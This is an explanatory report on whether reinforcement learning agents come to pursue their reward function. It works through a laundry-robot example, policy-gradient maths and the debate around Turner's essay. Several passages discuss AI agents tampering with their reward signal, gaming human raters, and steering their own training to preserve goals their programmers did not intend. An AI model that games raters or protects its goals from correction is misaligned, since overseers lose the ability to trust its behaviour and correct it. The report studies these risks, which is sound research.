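# Reward functions and learned goals: whether gradient descent must produce an agent that matches its reward

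## Reward, goal and what it would mean for them to match

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. A rule chosen by the designers, called the reward function, scores what the agent does, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that high scores become more frequent. Engineers have built game-playing programs and robot controllers this way, and they now use the method to turn language models into assistants. AI safety researchers dispute whether an agent trained this way must want whatever its reward function rewards and, if not, what determines what it wants.

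### A robot that picks up laundry

Suppose a household robot picks clothes up off the floor and drops them in a laundry basket. The flat and everything in it make up the robot's environment. A state is the condition of that environment at one moment, including the positions of the clothes, the basket and the robot. The robot's actions include rolling forward, gripping and letting go. Its policy is its rule for choosing among these actions, in this case a neural network that takes in the camera image and gives each action a probability.

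The reward function gives 1 each time a garment lands in the basket and 0 at every other moment. It looks only at the latest step and keeps no record of what came before, a property that specialists call Markov. One run, from a littered floor to the end of the session, is an episode. Adding up the rewards of an episode yields the return, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

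where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a robot that lands garments on its first and third steps earns 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Landing the same two garments on the fifth and tenth steps earns about 1.04, so speed pays. Training consists of many episodes, with small adjustments to the network's weights (gradient descent) that make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

The manufacturer cannot train in every home. Suppose it trains the robot in twenty test flats, where the basket is always white and everything on the floor is dirty. It then freezes the network and sells the robot. A customer's flat may have a blue basket, a white bathtub, and a clean pullover that a child has laid out on the floor for the morning.

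In ordinary talk, "the robot's goal" can mean three different things. The intended objective is what the designers want: dirty clothes reach the wash and clean ones stay where they are. The reward function is the rule they wrote down, which gives 1 for the clean pullover as well as for a muddy sock. The learned goal is the objective that best describes what the trained robot pursues, both in the test flats and in homes it has never seen. The field's vocabulary does not help to keep these apart. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" both for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon.

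The gap between intention and rule is the familiar one. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates it with King Midas, who got exactly the wish he had stated. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a common source of this gap. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Putting garments in the basket is such a means, since people want it only as a step towards clean clothes.

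The gap between the rule and the learned goal is less familiar, and it can exist even when the rule is perfect. "Clothes into the basket", "clothes into the white container" and "dirty clothes into the basket" all produce the same behaviour in the test flats, but not in the customer's home. There, a robot with the white-container goal fills the bathtub with clothes. A robot with the dirty-clothes goal leaves the clean pullover alone, as its designers hoped, even though this departs from its reward function.

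### Three readings of "match"

The claim that an agent matches its reward could be about the agent's score, its ranking of outcomes, or its attitude to the reward signal.

A *score match* holds when the agent earns close to the highest possible return in the situations it trained on. The term describes only how well the agent performs, not what produces that performance.

A *ranking match* is far more demanding. It requires that in every situation, including those it never met in training, the agent would favour outcome A over outcome B exactly when the reward function gives A the higher expected return.

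A *signal match* holds when the agent values the reward signal itself, the number it receives, and values clothes in baskets only because they produce that number. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a test for this: would the agent reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward?

Each of these three kinds of match can hold without the other two. The white-container robot has only a score match. It earns full marks in the test flats, but it ranks outcomes wrongly in the customer's home and isn't trying to raise any number. A robot whose training stopped early could have only a ranking match. In any home, it prefers the outcome with more garments in the basket, and would do so with the scoring equipment unplugged, but it scores poorly because it drops half of what it carries. A third robot has a signal match because it wants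 to raise the running total shown on a display by the door. It would rather tamper with the display than fill the basket with the display off. The reward function ranks those outcomes the other way round, so the robot has no ranking match. If it also falsely believes that waving at the display raises the total, it scores badly and has no score match either.

Once that false belief is corrected, a robot whose goal is to raise the figure on the display works as diligently as any other, because the display is out of reach in the test flats and filling the basket is the only way to make the figure rise. A high training score therefore cannot distinguish it from a robot whose goal is tidy floors.

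The distinction between ranking and signal depends on treating the reward function as a rule about clothes. If someone defines it as whatever number the equipment outputs, the two readings become one, and people often argue at cross purposes because they use different definitions. A reader's comment under *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner's essay, distinguishes maximising the reward function from maximising the number received. In either case, the comment adds, an agent may explicitly seek the thing or may only act in a way that looks like seeking it. The learned goal as defined above fits the second description, since it is what the agent's behaviour is organised around, whether or not the network contains a written-out objective.

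### Where the expectation of a match comes from

Common definitions of reinforcement learning make it easy to confuse the purpose of training with the goal of the trained network. Turner collects examples from widely cited introductions. One defines reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal"; another describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. These are sound descriptions of what training is for, since engineers would replace an algorithm that did not raise the return. But they give little information about what the finished network pursues, which is easy to miss when the subject of the sentence is "the agent".

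Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. If so, every goal can be specified as a reward function.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task could be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each of these forms, they proved that no Markov reward function can express some tasks in some environments.

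To see why, suppose the laundry robot works in two rooms, each with a blue and a white basket. The owner wants it to use blue in one room and white in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which colour. The state records which room the robot is in and nothing about its earlier choice. For both acceptable arrangements to earn the highest return, blue and white must each be a best choice in both rooms. But then using blue in both rooms also earns the highest return, which the owner does not want. No assignment of rewards to single steps avoids this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version by the same team, describes this structure abstractly and gives a simpler example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the current position.

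To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small random environments with four states and three actions, and checked how many a Markov reward could express. In almost every setting, a Markov reward could not express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The researchers caution that such trends may be particular to the environments they chose. They also give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward function or establish that none exists, and they suggest treating a negative answer as a sign that the state leaves out something the task needs. In the two-room case, once the state includes the colour of the last basket, a reward for switching colours expresses the task.

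*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis requires. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preference must meet four conditions from classical expected utility theory: it compares every pair of options, it contains no cycles, it stays the same when both options are mixed with the same chance of a third, and whenever one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good. These conditions guarantee a utility u for histories. With no further assumptions, the reward at each step can then be defined as the change in u that the step brings, though this reward may depend on the entire past.

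For a Markov reward they need a fifth condition. Put the same opening step t in front of two histories, and the strength of preference between them must change by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step alone. An owner for whom the doorbell makes tidiness matter more and quiet matter less violates this, since one factor has to serve for both. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

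u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t placed before it. Whether real goals satisfy the conditions is another matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that scalar reward excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds further limits in tasks that involve several objectives or an aversion to risk.

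This debate is about whether Alice can express her goal as a reward, not what goal a trained agent ends up with. Bob maximises reward by assumption, and Abel and colleagues explicitly leave the dynamics of learning to later work. The laundry robot could therefore still fill the bathtub even if the hypothesis held without exception.

### Optimised and optimising

*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes between a system that some process has optimised and a system that itself optimises. The essay informally presents ideas that Mikulik developed with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse. A bottle cap is only the first kind of system, because engineers have heavily refined it for a purpose but it has no goals of its own. Humans are both kinds. Evolution selected our ancestors for replication, but we pursue goals such as having a family or leaving a legacy, and seldom replication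 itself. Mikulik notes that donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if people wanted copies of their genes.

So optimising a network for reward does not settle whether it has a goal or what that goal is. Mikulik gives the example of an agent trained on mazes whose exits are always red doors. In a maze with blue exits and scattered red objects, it might find the exits, flounder, or navigate skilfully to the red objects. The last outcome is the most instructive because the agent's competence would carry over to the new maze without the intended goal.

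Mikulik adds an argument based on how training works. In the standard set-up, the policy chooses each action without using the reward, which the training procedure uses only afterwards to adjust the policy. Mikulik concludes that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, since one cannot pursue what one has no direct access to. This does not follow, because people pursue things they never perceive, such as the welfare of grandchildren not yet born, by forming an idea of them. A network could likewise come to represent its reward function accurately, as Mikulik allows. The argument does show that training does not copy the reward function into the policy, so if the learned goal matches the reward function, something about training must explain the match.

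The evolution analogy refutes the inference from "selected for X" to "pursues X", since a single counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show how often the two diverge in neural networks. It also has a limit when applied to recent systems. For nearly all of human evolution nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour a motive to increase it. A language model has typically trained on a vast body of text before reinforcement learning, including some about reward functions, graders and test scores, so it may already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

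Mikulik's essay also introduces the now-common terms outer alignment, which is agreement between the intended objective and the reward function, and inner alignment, which is agreement between the reward function and the learned goal. Achieving both would give the designers what they want, but Mikulik notes that alignment doesn't require both. Training might produce the intended goal from an imperfect reward, as with the robot that spares the clean pullover. An exact match between the learned goal and the reward function is therefore neither guaranteed nor always desirable.

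According to the reply to Turner, running a policy trained by current methods "does not necessarily result" in a system that acts to maximise the reward function. Training still rules out some goals because it acts directly on the score, and a robot that throws clothes out of the window would score badly in the twenty test flats. The goals that would have earned top marks there form what *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the training-compatible goal set. A twenty-first flat with a blue basket would remove the white-container goal from this set. Where the data leave several goals in the set, the biases of gradient descent, the order of the training data and whatever the network had learned beforehand can still make one of them much more likely than the rest.

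## How a reward changes the network

The reward affects the laundry robot only after it has acted, when the training procedure adjusts the network's weights. Engineers use policy-gradient methods to train robots, game-playing agents and language models, and the adjustment these methods make is simple enough to work through by hand. Much of the dispute about what goals trained agents learn depends on the details of this adjustment.

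### One update by hand

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. At each step, the program draws one action at random according to the network's probabilities, and at the end of the episode it adds up the return. For every weight in the network, the program then calculates whether a slight increase would have made the chosen actions more likely or less likely. It shifts each weight in the direction that makes them more likely, in proportion to the return:

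θ ← θ + αG Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for all the weights, α for the step size, a small number that the engineers choose, and G for the return of the episode. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gave to action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and Σₜ is a sum over the steps of the episode. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast the quantity after it rises as each weight increases. After an episode with a high return, the robot becomes more likely to repeat what it did. A return of zero changes nothing, and a negative return makes the same actions less likely.

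To see why the formula contains a logarithm, take an episode of a single step in which action a earns r(a). The engineers want to raise the expected reward, J = Σₐ π(a) r(a), so they need its gradient. Computing it directly would require the reward of every action, including those the robot has never tried. But the slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), which gives

∇J = Σₐ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

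The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the robot's policy, so the program can estimate it by letting the robot act and averaging the results. The same reasoning applies to longer episodes. On average, REINFORCE therefore moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

The only information the program needs about the reward is the number that followed each action, which may come from a sensor or from a person pressing a button. It doesn't need a formula for the reward, and it never takes the gradient of r. If two reward functions agree on every step the robot takes in training, then training with either one produces the same weights, given the same random draws, even if the functions differ everywhere else.

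Suppose the robot chooses between two actions, the first earning a reward of 1 and the second 0. The network keeps a raw score, or logit, for each action. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. If the robot samples the first action, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first logit and −0.5 for the second. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of the first action rises to 0.73. If the robot samples the second action instead, the program multiplies the gradient by the reward of 0, so the logits don't change.

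Another success would raise the probability only from 0.73 to 0.82, because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more likely. Once an agent reliably does what earns the reward, further rewards hardly change it.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the typical return, and multiply by G − b instead of G. With b at 0.5, the first action counts as +0.5 and the second as −0.5. Either sample now moves the logits to 0.25 and −0.25, so the robot learns as much from the poor choice as from the good one. Without the baseline, the first logit rose by 0.5 half of the time and by nothing the other half, which also averages 0.25. The average always stays the same, provided that b does not depend on the action sampled. The baseline's share of the expected update is

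b Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = b ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A good baseline reduces the scatter of individual updates around their average. For the same reason, paying the robot 101 and 100 in place of 1 and 0 would leave the average update as it was. Only the difference between the two rewards teaches it anything.

In a longer episode, the return scales the update for every action, whether or not the action helped earn it. A robot that spins before dropping a sock into the basket becomes more likely to spin again. Over many episodes this effect averages out, and discounting lowers the return when the robot spins, because spinning delays the reward. Practical algorithms reduce the noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it, and by training a second network, the critic, to predict the return, which is then used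 as the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used refinement, also limits how far one batch of experience can shift the action probabilities. With language models, developers often add a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model, so the reward is only part of what training optimises.

### Rewards the robot never collects

Suppose the robot also has a third action that earns 10 and has a starting probability of one in a million. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that the robot never tries it is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99%. In those runs, the reward of 10 has no effect on training, which would have gone the same way if the third action had earned 0 or −1,000.

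Rewarding the first action makes the agent even less likely to discover the third action's large reward. Each reward for the first action lowers the probability of the others, and by the time the first action's probability has reached 0.99, the third's has dropped to about one in five million. The large reward can strongly change the network, but only if the agent tries the third action and receives it. If the agent had tried it once at the start, a single update would have raised its probability from one in a million to 0.77.

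In a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Oliver Sourbut states the rule and its main exception: an action that the agent has never tried cannot gain from its reward, except as a side effect of generalisation. The exception doesn't apply to the three logits because they are independent numbers. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so a reward for picking up a red sock may also make the robot more likely to pick up a red towel. This effect depends on what the network treats as similar, not on the reward for picking up the towel, so the robot would reach for the towel even if the reward function penalised towels.

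Engineers can widen the search by adding randomness to the robot's choices, but randomness seldom produces a long and exact sequence. For example, a strategy game might have a glitch that gives a huge reward after 300 precise commands. Even an agent that got each command right nine times out of ten would complete the sequence in only about 2 of every 100 trillion attempts. A policy that exploits the glitch would be by far the best, but training would almost certainly never produce it.

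### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Textbooks nevertheless contain proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest return. Value iteration is the classic case. The program keeps a table with an estimated value V(s) for every state and repeatedly replaces each entry:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The new estimate is the reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce that error to less than a hundredth of its original size, whatever the starting values were. An agent that then always picks the action with the highest estimated value acts optimally.

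In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner applies this to a person by imagining an enormously rewarding drug on the other side of the world. With each sweep, the drug's value would spread to neighbouring states, then to their neighbours, until it reached the person's home and they set off to get the drug. People don't work like this, and most never try the drug.

The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. Value iteration needs a table with an entry for every state, as well as full knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each pair of state and action from experience, doesn't need that knowledge, but its convergence proof applies only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For policy gradients, the general results show only that the weights approach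 a point where the gradient is zero, which may be no better than a local optimum.

Stronger proofs exist for policies stored as a table of logits, when training uses the exact gradient and the starting states cover the whole environment. Such a proof can mean little in practice, as the three-action example shows. With exact gradients, every step would raise the third action's logit, because the calculation includes its reward whether or not the robot has tried it. But the first step would raise it by less than 0.00001. The action would eventually become the most likely, but only long after any ordinary training run had stopped.

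When the conditions hold, the learned goal can differ little from the reward function, because the agent has already dealt with every state and there is no new situation in which a different goal could affect its behaviour. The robot's large network, by contrast, almost never receives the same camera image twice, so it must always generalise. Its weights are shared across images, so a correction for one image also changes its behaviour on others, and some methods of learning values with a network can fail to converge.

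Turner relies most on an argument about exploration. He argues that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents will not explore that way, and they will not try tampering with their own reward either. This is more convincing for robots than for programs in a simulator, which can crash repeatedly without lasting damage. Software agents may also be able to try tampering with little risk.

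### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* concludes from these limits that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. In this report's terms, a signal match is unlikely. The essay also concludes that designers should think of reward as a reinforcement schedule that shapes the network, not as a statement of how good outcomes are. In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent chooses actions from observations without using a separate model to predict consequences.

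A reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and nothing in the update formula inserts a thought about reward. Turner's essay originally made the stronger claim that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the action. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote the most detailed reply, asked how a language model that started with mere statistical associations could then ever come to think about the meaning of words. Turner withdrew the stronger wording in November 2022 as untrue in general. Gradient descent evidently builds computations that were absent at the start, so an agent with no thoughts about reward early in training could still acquire them.

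Turner's next premise is that updates strengthen rules about whatever the network represents when the reward arrives. While a robot is putting rubbish into a bin, its network presumably represents the rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so rewards strengthen rules about those things. In his analogy, a person who eats pizza with friends because they are hungry and like the company becomes more likely to act on such motives, while a person who goes thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" becomes a little more of a reward-seeker. Turner accepts that an agent could become a reward-seeker this way, but sees no reason to expect it early in training. He says one might as well worry that a robot trained in a blue room will come to care about blue walls.

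The comparison with blue walls is weaker than it looks, because wall colour stops predicting reward as soon as training moves to another room, whereas the expectation of reward remains relevant in every task. Turner concedes part of this. He says that with a broad enough range of tasks, reward-directed thinking might gain strength from all of them, while each task-specific habit gains strength only in its own context. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the same reason why training might favour models that pursue reward or something close to it. Turner also conceded in 2025 that pretraining on text could supply thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

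The last premise is that by the time an agent understands that a certain button triggers its reward, training has already given it other goals, such as getting rubbish into bins. If it considers pressing the button, it can foresee that the resulting update would make it press the button again and again, until it no longer cared about rubbish. That outcome is bad by the standard of its present goal, so it leaves the button alone. Turner advises keeping the button out of the agent's reach until it can reason like this.

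Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, developed this premise in the discussion. An agent that has come to want completed tasks may deliberately avoid the rare situations in which reward and task completion diverge, much as a sensible person avoids highly addictive drugs. Byrnes was not wholly reassured, because an agent could use the same foresight to preserve its goals before they matched what its programmers wanted. Daniel Filan doubted that the avoidance would last. He argued that a complicated environment rewards the habit of trying new things, and that this habit should push an agent towards whatever brings reward. Turner replied that the habit would gradually become more selective and exclude experiments likely to corrupt the agent's values. Either way, this step assumes that the agent can predict its own training and already has a stable goal, and the policy-gradient formula alone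 does not establish either assumption.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is moderate. Turner expects capable agents to have some desire for reward, but not as their main motive. He regards humans as the best remaining evidence for agents that value reward intrinsically, and guesses in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. By the essay's own test, that choice would make them reward optimisers, at least where food is concerned. Christiano thinks humans are weak evidence either way, since the brain seems to contain much besides reinforcement learning.

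Chris van Merwijk, one of the researchers whose ideas Mikulik presented in *Utility ≠ Reward*, had a different objection to Turner's second conclusion, about how to think of reward. He accepted that reward acts only by reinforcement but argued that refusing to call it an objective then adds no information about how the agent works. He seems right, but the choice of words can still affect what engineers do. Turner advises them to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what each reward will strengthen. Richard Ngo replied that there are still good reasons to improve reward functions, because rewarding an agent for lying will tend to make it less honest.

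### Agents that plan

Turner's argument covers only model-free methods, so it leaves out agents that predict where each action would lead, score the predicted futures and choose the best. If such an agent scores futures with the reward function itself, it pursues that function by construction. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise expected reward, but denies that real training approaches it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is a more practical example. It searches through future positions for those it expects to win, and its reward function rewards winning.

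This is much closer to a ranking match than to a signal match. AlphaZero's search works on board positions and has no representation of its training equipment, so it cannot prefer a forged score to a won game. A household robot whose planner predicted the number on the display by the door could prefer to forge that number.

An agent's behavior can depend heavily on how it scores possible futures, as an exchange under *Reward is not the optimization target* shows. Turner imagined an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. He argued that it might stay out of the maze because it would foresee that the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker that collects fewer raspberries. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict its own updates should also be able to predict the reward, and that any sensible planner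 would then take the blueberry. He expected EfficientZero, a planning algorithm for games, to do so.

Cannell is right if the planner scores futures with an accurate model of the reward. But many planners rely heavily on a learned value function, and one trained only on raspberries may assign no particular value to the blueberry. A learned reward model has the same weakness, because it can predict 100 for a blueberry only if it has data on blueberries or generalises correctly from something else. Planning therefore extends the influence of rewards the agent has already encountered, but does not reveal new ones.

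A model-free algorithm can also train a network that learns and plans by itself, and Turner's restriction does not exclude this case. Suppose REINFORCE trains two networks to choose between two levers. One lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the experimenter occasionally swaps these probabilities. The first network has no information about the past, while the second has a memory and receives its own recent choices and rewards as input. After training, the experimenter freezes both networks' weights and swaps the probabilities again. The network without memory keeps favouring the same lever indefinitely. If training has gone well, the network with memory switches levers after a run of failures, even though its weights have not changed.

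An ideal reasoner in its place might begin with a 1% suspicion that the levers have been swapped. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before it, so the odds of a swap grow from 1:99 to 64:99 after three failures in a row and to 256:99 after four. A swap is then more likely than not, and the reasoner should change levers. REINFORCE doesn't perform this calculation, but it rewards networks that come close to performing it. A comment under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a discussion of such results, argues that this is unsurprising because an intelligent system can learn quickly, so any intelligent policy must be able to learn while it runs, without gradient descent.

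"Use whichever lever pays out" describes the second network much better than "pull the left lever", so training has brought it closer to its reward function than Turner's account suggests. We can't tell whether the network pursues the payout or the number on its input, because the two always arrived together. An inner learner also need not adopt the outer objective. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, trains a fast inner one that learns from little data but may be misguided. The lever network shows that model-free training can produce an agent that takes reward into account, but not how often the inner objective and the reward function agree.

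### How close an imperfect search can come

Researchers on both sides accept that gradient descent seldom finds the best possible policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines "optimising" as running a search process such as gradient descent, whether or not it reaches an optimum. But an imperfect search can still end up near a policy that maximises reward, and Christiano's main objection to *Reward is not the optimization target* is of this kind. He argues that when a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, which is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to move the system that way.

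In Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra puts the burden of proof on those who expect that a powerful model will not simply do whatever scores highest. She argues that they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls in advance and be right many times. For instance, they might predict that a model will approach purple objects because that goal is more natural for gradient descent to find. The test is fair, but it also applies to her side, because predicting that training will produce a reward-maximiser means picking one outcome from the many that would score about equally well.

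How strongly training favors the higher-scoring policy depends on the episodes in which the two policies act differently. Suppose the reward function rewards putting a clean pullover in the basket as well as a muddy sock, but the robot has come to want only dirty clothes there. Suppose also that a clean pullover lies on the floor in one training episode out of a thousand. In the other 999, "dirty clothes" and "any clothes" lead to the same actions, so the score doesn't favor either goal. A million episodes contain about a thousand pullovers. If the robot still picks up one in ten, it will collect at least a hundred or so rewards, each reinforcing that behavior, and will probably stop leaving clean clothes on the floor. If the chance of picking up each pullover has already dropped to one in a million, there is a 99.9% probability that the robot never picks one up during training and so continues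 to leave them.

Even a robot that loses its restraint has only learned the goal of getting any clothes into the basket. Training would favour a desire for the reward signal only if the equipment made mistakes in some episodes, such as counting a garment whenever the robot knocked against the basket. Such mistakes may be rare in a well-built test flat, but Lukas Finnveden pointed out that they are not rare when people do the scoring. A model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. These small opportunities occur throughout training, so the model can benefit from them without making an unlikely discovery. Such a model is therefore a harder case for Turner than the robot.

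Wei Dai described step by step how the desire could arise. An agent receives its reward as an input, grows curious about this number, notices that it varies with its own behaviour, and asks itself whether raising it would be good. If a slight change of weights would make it answer "good", and that answer leads to more reward, the updates should favour the change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had prompted the essay, replied that the algorithm cannot look ahead like this, because no reward arrives to strengthen the answer "good" unless the agent sometimes gives it. Matthew "Vaniver" Gray countered that a network might start with a weak disposition of this kind, which training could amplify. Turner doubted that such a disposition would be present, and added that simpler habits learned earlier would already be collecting the reward and would leave little gradient for it. The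 worked example supports his last point, since another success adds almost nothing to the probability of an action that is already nearly certain.

Charlie Steiner proposed an experiment that would separate these positions. An agent in a small grid world has an easy task near its starting point. Later in the episode, a machine in a distant part of the grid sets a pattern of buttons that determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern reflects whether the agent did the task, and in the rest it is random. The agent could also walk over and change the buttons itself. Steiner expected a plain policy-gradient agent to learn the task but never learn to use the buttons if pressing them at random usually brought a very bad reward. If random presses did little harm, he expected a sizeable share of such agents to learn to use the buttons. He expected a sizeable share of planning agents to learn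 this even when random presses were harmful, and he thought algorithms built for intensive exploration would learn it more often still. Turner replied that he would make roughly the same predictions.

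## Which goals fit the training data

For any policy that a training run produces, infinitely many goals would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Some of these goals differ only in form, because agents that pursue them act alike in every environment. Others lead the agent to make different choices when it meets something new. More varied training can rule out many of these, though seldom all.

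### A set defined by behaviour

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They treat a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each state. The training-compatible goal set consists of all reward functions under which the trained agent's action in every visited state is the best available there, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.

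This definition doesn't refer to the reward function that the designers used. That function belongs to the set only if the agent learned to act optimally on the training data, as Krakovna and Kramar assume. This assumption can fail, as with the robot that almost certainly never tried its third action, worth 10. If each action leads to its own state, the robot's settled habit of taking the first action fits a reward function of 1, 0 and −1,000. It doesn't fit the training reward of 1, 0 and 10, under which the third action would have been better.

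Read strictly, the definition also treats every mistake as intended. If a robot always drops heavy towels halfway to the basket, its behavior fits only goals that give it no reason to carry them further. A looser definition could admit every goal under which the agent comes within some margin of the best return. This would usually readmit the designers' reward function, along with many other functions that the strict version excludes.

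Another objection, from a critic of the paper, is that "the agent's behaviour on the training data" may be ambiguous because agents change while they learn. If a manufacturer freezes a robot's network before selling it, the phrase clearly refers to what the final network would do in the states that training covered. But an agent that keeps learning after its release has no final network, and the set of goals that fit its behaviour changes with every update.

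Krakovna and Kramar treat the rewards of states the agent never visited as free to vary, because they do not affect the rewards received in training. They say that shuffling these rewards among the unvisited states gives a goal that still belongs to the set. This claim needs a restriction for unvisited states that the agent could have reached. Suppose the front doors of the test flats were open but the robot never went out. If its goal had placed an enormous value on the stairwell, leaving would have been the best action, so the robot's behaviour is evidence against that goal. But the robot could not have reached the customer's bathtub from any test flat, so its training places no limit on how much it might value a bathtub full of clothes.

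### The inequalities a goal must satisfy

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and its mathematics describes the shape of the set of reward functions that fit that behaviour. For example, suppose a robot is always in either the hall or the laundry room, chooses at each step where to be next, and always chooses the laundry room. It gets reward x for a step in the hall and y for a step in the laundry room, with a discount of 0.9. If it stays in the laundry room forever, it collects y + 0.9y + 0.81y + … = 10y. If it spends one step in the hall first, it collects x + 9y. Choosing the laundry room is best if 10y is at least x + 9y, which means that y must be at least x.

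So any pair of rewards with y ≥ x fits the training data. The robot may like the laundry room and be indifferent to the hall (x = 0, y = 1), or it may dislike both but dislike the laundry room slightly less (x = −10, y = −9).

The same calculation works for any finite environment. Let R be the list of rewards and P the table of probabilities with which the robot's policy takes it from each state to every other. The value of each state under this policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γPV, and solving for V gives

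V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. If Pₐ is the corresponding table for taking action a everywhere, the policy is optimal exactly when

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every state for every action a. The left side compares where the robot's own action leads with where action a would lead, on the assumption that the robot then goes back to its policy. These one-step comparisons are enough, because if no single departure from the policy pays, no series of departures pays either.

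The environment and the policy determine everything in these inequalities except R, and the inequalities are linear in R. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used this structure in 2000. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Ng and Russell started with the class of state-based rewards that make a given policy optimal, then used linear programming to choose one.

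They had to pick one because so many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. If R satisfies them, so does R multiplied by any positive number, and if two reward functions satisfy them, so does their sum. These properties make the set a convex cone, and its tip is the reward function that gives zero everywhere. That function satisfies every inequality as 0 ≥ 0, because all behaviour earns the agent the same reward. Cao and colleagues point out that any constant reward also satisfies them, which is true as long as the agent cannot change the length of its episodes.

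Ng and Russell dealt with such empty solutions by choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the choice reflects the analyst's preference for sharp separation rather than a fact about the agent. If the robot in the hall is indifferent between the rooms and goes to the laundry room out of habit, the analyst cannot learn this from the inequalities.

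### Differences that never show

Some differences among the goals that fit the training data are harmless. Doubling all rewards doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best in every environment. The scale can still matter during training because it changes the size of the updates, but we can't distinguish two agents that optimally pursue R and 2R by their choices.

A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and change the reward for each step to

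F′ = F + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where F is the original reward. Over an episode these additions cancel one another, apart from the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

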